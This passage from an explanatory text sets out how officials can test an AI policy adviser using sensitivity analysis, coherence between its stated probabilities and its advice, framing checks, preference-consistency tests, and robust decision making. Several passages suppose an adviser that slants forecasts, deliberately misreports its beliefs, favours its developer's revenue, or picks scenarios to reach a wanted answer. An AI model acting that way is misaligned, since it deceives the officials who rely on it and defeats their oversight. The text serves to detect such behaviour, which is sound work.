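The calculation above is a simple sensitivity test, which varies the inputs within a plausible range to check whether the recommendation changes. The next table starts from the first repair, where P(E) is 0.21 and the programme is fully effective, so the advice is not to launch. It shows how far each input would have to move, on its own, to reverse that advice.

| Input | Current value | Value at which launching breaks even |
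|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| P(E given A) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| P(E given not A) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Loss from an explosion | 20 | 23.8 |
| Cost of the programme | 5 | 4.2 |

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to rule out such changes. Smaller changes are also enough if they occur together. For example, raising P(A) to 0.55 and P(E given A) to 0.44 takes P(E) just past 0.25. The advice not to launch is therefore fragile, and an adviser that gives it confidently is overstating its case.

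Fragile advice isn't necessarily dangerous, because near the threshold the two options have almost the same expected value. The test is most useful when it finds an input, such as the programme's effectiveness here, with some plausible values that would make the decision very bad.

An adviser that slants its forecasts can pass the test more easily than an honest one. The slanted adviser from earlier, whose coherent numbers put P(E) at 0.52, would still recommend the programme if it averted only half the loss. The original adviser would not, because its forecast started closer to the threshold. The ranges for the test should therefore come from a source other than the adviser, such as an expert panel.

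### Whether the advice follows from the adviser's own numbers

An adviser could also put P(E) at 0.21, accept the government's costs and losses, and recommend the programme anyway. Officials can check for this by asking for the probability in one conversation and the recommendation in another. A mismatch would mean that the advice isn't based on the stated probability, or that the adviser is applying its own values.

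Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested language models in much this way on four kinds of medical diagnosis, with 200 cases of each. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

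The first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model used in choosing. If, among patients given a 30% chance of heart disease, those the model diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it clears, its choices reflect information that the 30% left out. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test, but the gaps were small for the better models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama.

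The second test checks whether a model's choices move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. It makes no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same, and one (Llama on children with fever) failed.

Only the second test can be used for E, because the first requires knowing the outcome, such as which patients were actually ill. A government could write 50 fictional briefings in which the evidence for an explosion ranges from weak to strong, and check whether the adviser recommends the programme more often as its own P(E) rises. Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests would not expose a sophisticated model that deliberately misreports its beliefs.

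They also ran a version of the expected evidence check that the government's adviser failed. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. An adviser with coherent probabilities may still give advice that ignores them, so officials need to test both whether the probabilities are coherent and whether the advice follows from them.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) provides some more favourable evidence. It reports that models' decisions about whether to attempt tasks were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated. The standard was lenient, since it allowed any attitude to risk as long as the model preferred more profit to less.

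### The same decision in different words

A recommendation should not depend on how an official phrases the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a follow-up to the diagnosis study, put the same decisions to nine models in three ways. One gave a probability above which to act. Another said how much worse it was to miss a real case than to act on a false one. The third offered a bet that gained r points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. For anyone who cares only about the average result, the three are equivalent when the probability threshold is

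t = 1/(r + 1).

The emergency programme fits this formula. Launching it before an explosion saves 15 units (the loss of 20, less the cost of 5), and launching it when no explosion comes wastes 5, so r is 3 and t is 0.25. The adviser should give the same advice whether an official tells it to recommend the programme if P(E) is above 25%, says that a missed explosion is three times as bad as a wasted programme, or describes a bet at 3 to 1.

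Smolin and Wilder used decisions about screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Weaker models decided differently depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision looked like a bet. They may simply have been more risk-averse when betting. The strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, was largely unaffected by the wording.

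Officials can use the formula in reverse to find out what values an adviser is applying. They would describe the programme, leave out the costs and losses, and tell the adviser to assume that P(E) is 5%, then 10%, and so on. If the adviser first recommends the programme at 10%, it is treating a missed explosion as nine times as bad as a wasted programme. The government may think three times is right, and deciding this is the government's job.

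Answers from separate conversations can also differ because the model's reasoning varies from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about a case several times, and then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A single mismatch between the adviser's probability and its recommendation is therefore weak evidence of a fault, so officials should repeat both questions before drawing a conclusion.

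### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose the adviser prefers the emergency programme to treaty talks, treaty talks to waiting, and waiting to the emergency programme. These preferences are intransitive. If an official asks it to compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, the option introduced last will always win, so the order of the official's questions would determine the policy.

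Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such circles by making options better or worse. If a model prefers X to Y, it should also prefer an improved X to Y. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and created three better and three worse versions of each, with checks meant to ensure that these ran in order from worst to best. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, reversing the order of the two options half the time.

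A sequence of seven versions passed if each better version won at least as often as every worse one against the same alternative. GPT-5.4 passed on 41% of the sequences without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, so choosing a larger model does not guarantee more consistent preferences. The standard is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence, so Ajayi and colleagues also used other measures. Still, these results count against earlier claims that coherent values emerge as models grow.

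The government can use this method. It could ask the adviser about the same programme at a cost of 4 units instead of 5, or with an independent audit added for free, and check that the adviser's support doesn't fall. To run this test, the government doesn't need a view on whether an explosion is likely.

### Testing beliefs and values together

Andrews, cited earlier on de Finetti's theorem, proposes similar exact tests for choices. In one, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, a model spends a budget on several goods at varying prices. If it buys bundle X when Y would have cost less, and elsewhere buys Y when X would have cost less, no stable set of preferences can explain both purchases. Afriat proved that if the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind, even through a longer chain of bundles, some set of preferences explains them all. In one study, GPT-3.5 scored above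 0.997 out of a maximum of 1 on a common index of consistency, but the study offered only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes contradictions harder to find.

A model could have consistent preferences and coherent probabilities and still fail to combine them. To test for this failure, Andrews uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about choices under uncertainty. The model divides a budget among tickets that each pay a dollar in one possible future. A computer then checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single attitude to money could explain all the model's purchases.

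Suppose tickets that pay $1 if E happens cost 40 cents, tickets that pay $1 if it doesn't cost 60 cents, and an adviser buys more of the first kind than the second. Anyone who doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake would do that only if they thought P(E) was at least 0.40. Later the prices change to 20 and 80 cents, and the adviser buys more of the second kind, which makes sense only if P(E) is at most 0.20. The adviser fails because no single belief about E fits both purchases, however much or little the adviser dislikes risk.

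The method never asks the adviser to state a probability, so the adviser can't pass by reciting a coherent set of numbers. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models. The method also uses choices about money, so a government would have to assume that an adviser that chooses consistently among tickets also gives consistent advice about policy. An adviser that always favoured whatever raised its developer's revenue could pass all of these tests, so officials also need to infer the values behind its choices.

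### Options the adviser left out

All of these tests take the list of options as given. The adviser compared launching an emergency programme with doing nothing, and that comparison could be flawless even if a better option was missing from the list.

One such option is to prepare now and launch later if the evidence gets worse. Suppose the government spends 1 unit on preparations and launches the full programme only if the outside audit described earlier finds AI progress at four times the old pace. The adviser gave that result a 30% chance, and it would raise P(E) from 0.21 to 0.49. The expected gain is

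−1 + 0.30 × (20 × 0.49 − 5) = 0.44.

Launching at once has an expected loss of 0.8, and doing nothing gains nothing, so the missing option is better than both. This holds only if the later programme is nearly as good as an immediate one. If the delay caused the later programme to avert less than about 85% of the loss, the preparations would not be worth making.

Officials can look for missing options by having people or other AI systems list their own before they see the adviser's. They can also ask the adviser for the best alternative it rejected and what would have to be true for that alternative to be the better choice. An adviser that has considered only one course of action will struggle to answer, although a fluent one may invent something plausible.

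### Robust decision making

So far the choice between options has relied on probabilities that nobody can check. Robust decision making is meant to rely on them less. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for problems such as long-term water and climate policy, where experts disagree on the odds. They simulate each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to cope with them. They prefer an option that does acceptably in most futures to one that does best in the future they consider most likely.

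The table shows how the idea applies to the government's three options, with losses in units. The figures are based on the assumption that the programme prevents the whole loss from an explosion unless the programme itself provoked the explosion, for example by alarming a rival country into a race.

| Future | Do nothing | Launch now | Prepare and wait for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explosion, ordinary audit | 0 | 5 | 1 |
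| No explosion, dramatic audit | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Explosion after a dramatic audit | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Explosion after an ordinary audit | 20 | 5 | 21 |
| Explosion only if the government launches now | 0 | 25 | 1 |

A common measure of robustness is regret, the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same future. In the first four futures, the largest regret from launching now is 5, compared with 15 for doing nothing and 16 for waiting. Launching looks like the robust choice, but it has the highest expected loss of the three when P(E) is 0.21.

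The fifth future changes the result. Launching now has a regret of 25 there, so doing nothing has the smallest maximum regret.

Critics of robust decision making object that it hides probabilities in the choice of futures. In the table, whoever decides whether the fifth row is plausible enough to include also decides the recommendation, without having to say how likely a provoked explosion is. An adviser that wanted a particular answer could get it by adding or dropping a row. Simulating thousands of futures doesn't remove the problem, because someone still chooses the range of each input.

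A related approach allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Andrews notes that ordinary expected value may be too narrow a standard, since some people think a system facing real uncertainty should prefer known risks to unknown ones. One alternative judges each option by its worst expected result over a range of probabilities. If P(E) could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.35, doing nothing has an expected loss of up to 7, and launching a fully effective programme costs 5 whatever happens, so the cautious choice is to launch. But if the top of the range were 0.24, doing nothing would have an expected loss of at most 4.8 and would be the cautious choice. The recommendation therefore still depends on a judgement about probability, in this case how high the range should go.

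Defenders of robust decision making can reply that it only postpones the use of probabilities. Analysts first find the few conditions that would change the decision, and people then argue about how likely those conditions are. This is a good reply when the analysts take the second step. In the example, suppose P(E) without the programme is 0.30 and the programme would avert the whole loss from any explosion it didn't provoke. Launching is then better than doing nothing only if the chance that it provokes an explosion is below 5%. The adviser should have to give its own estimate of that chance and defend it.
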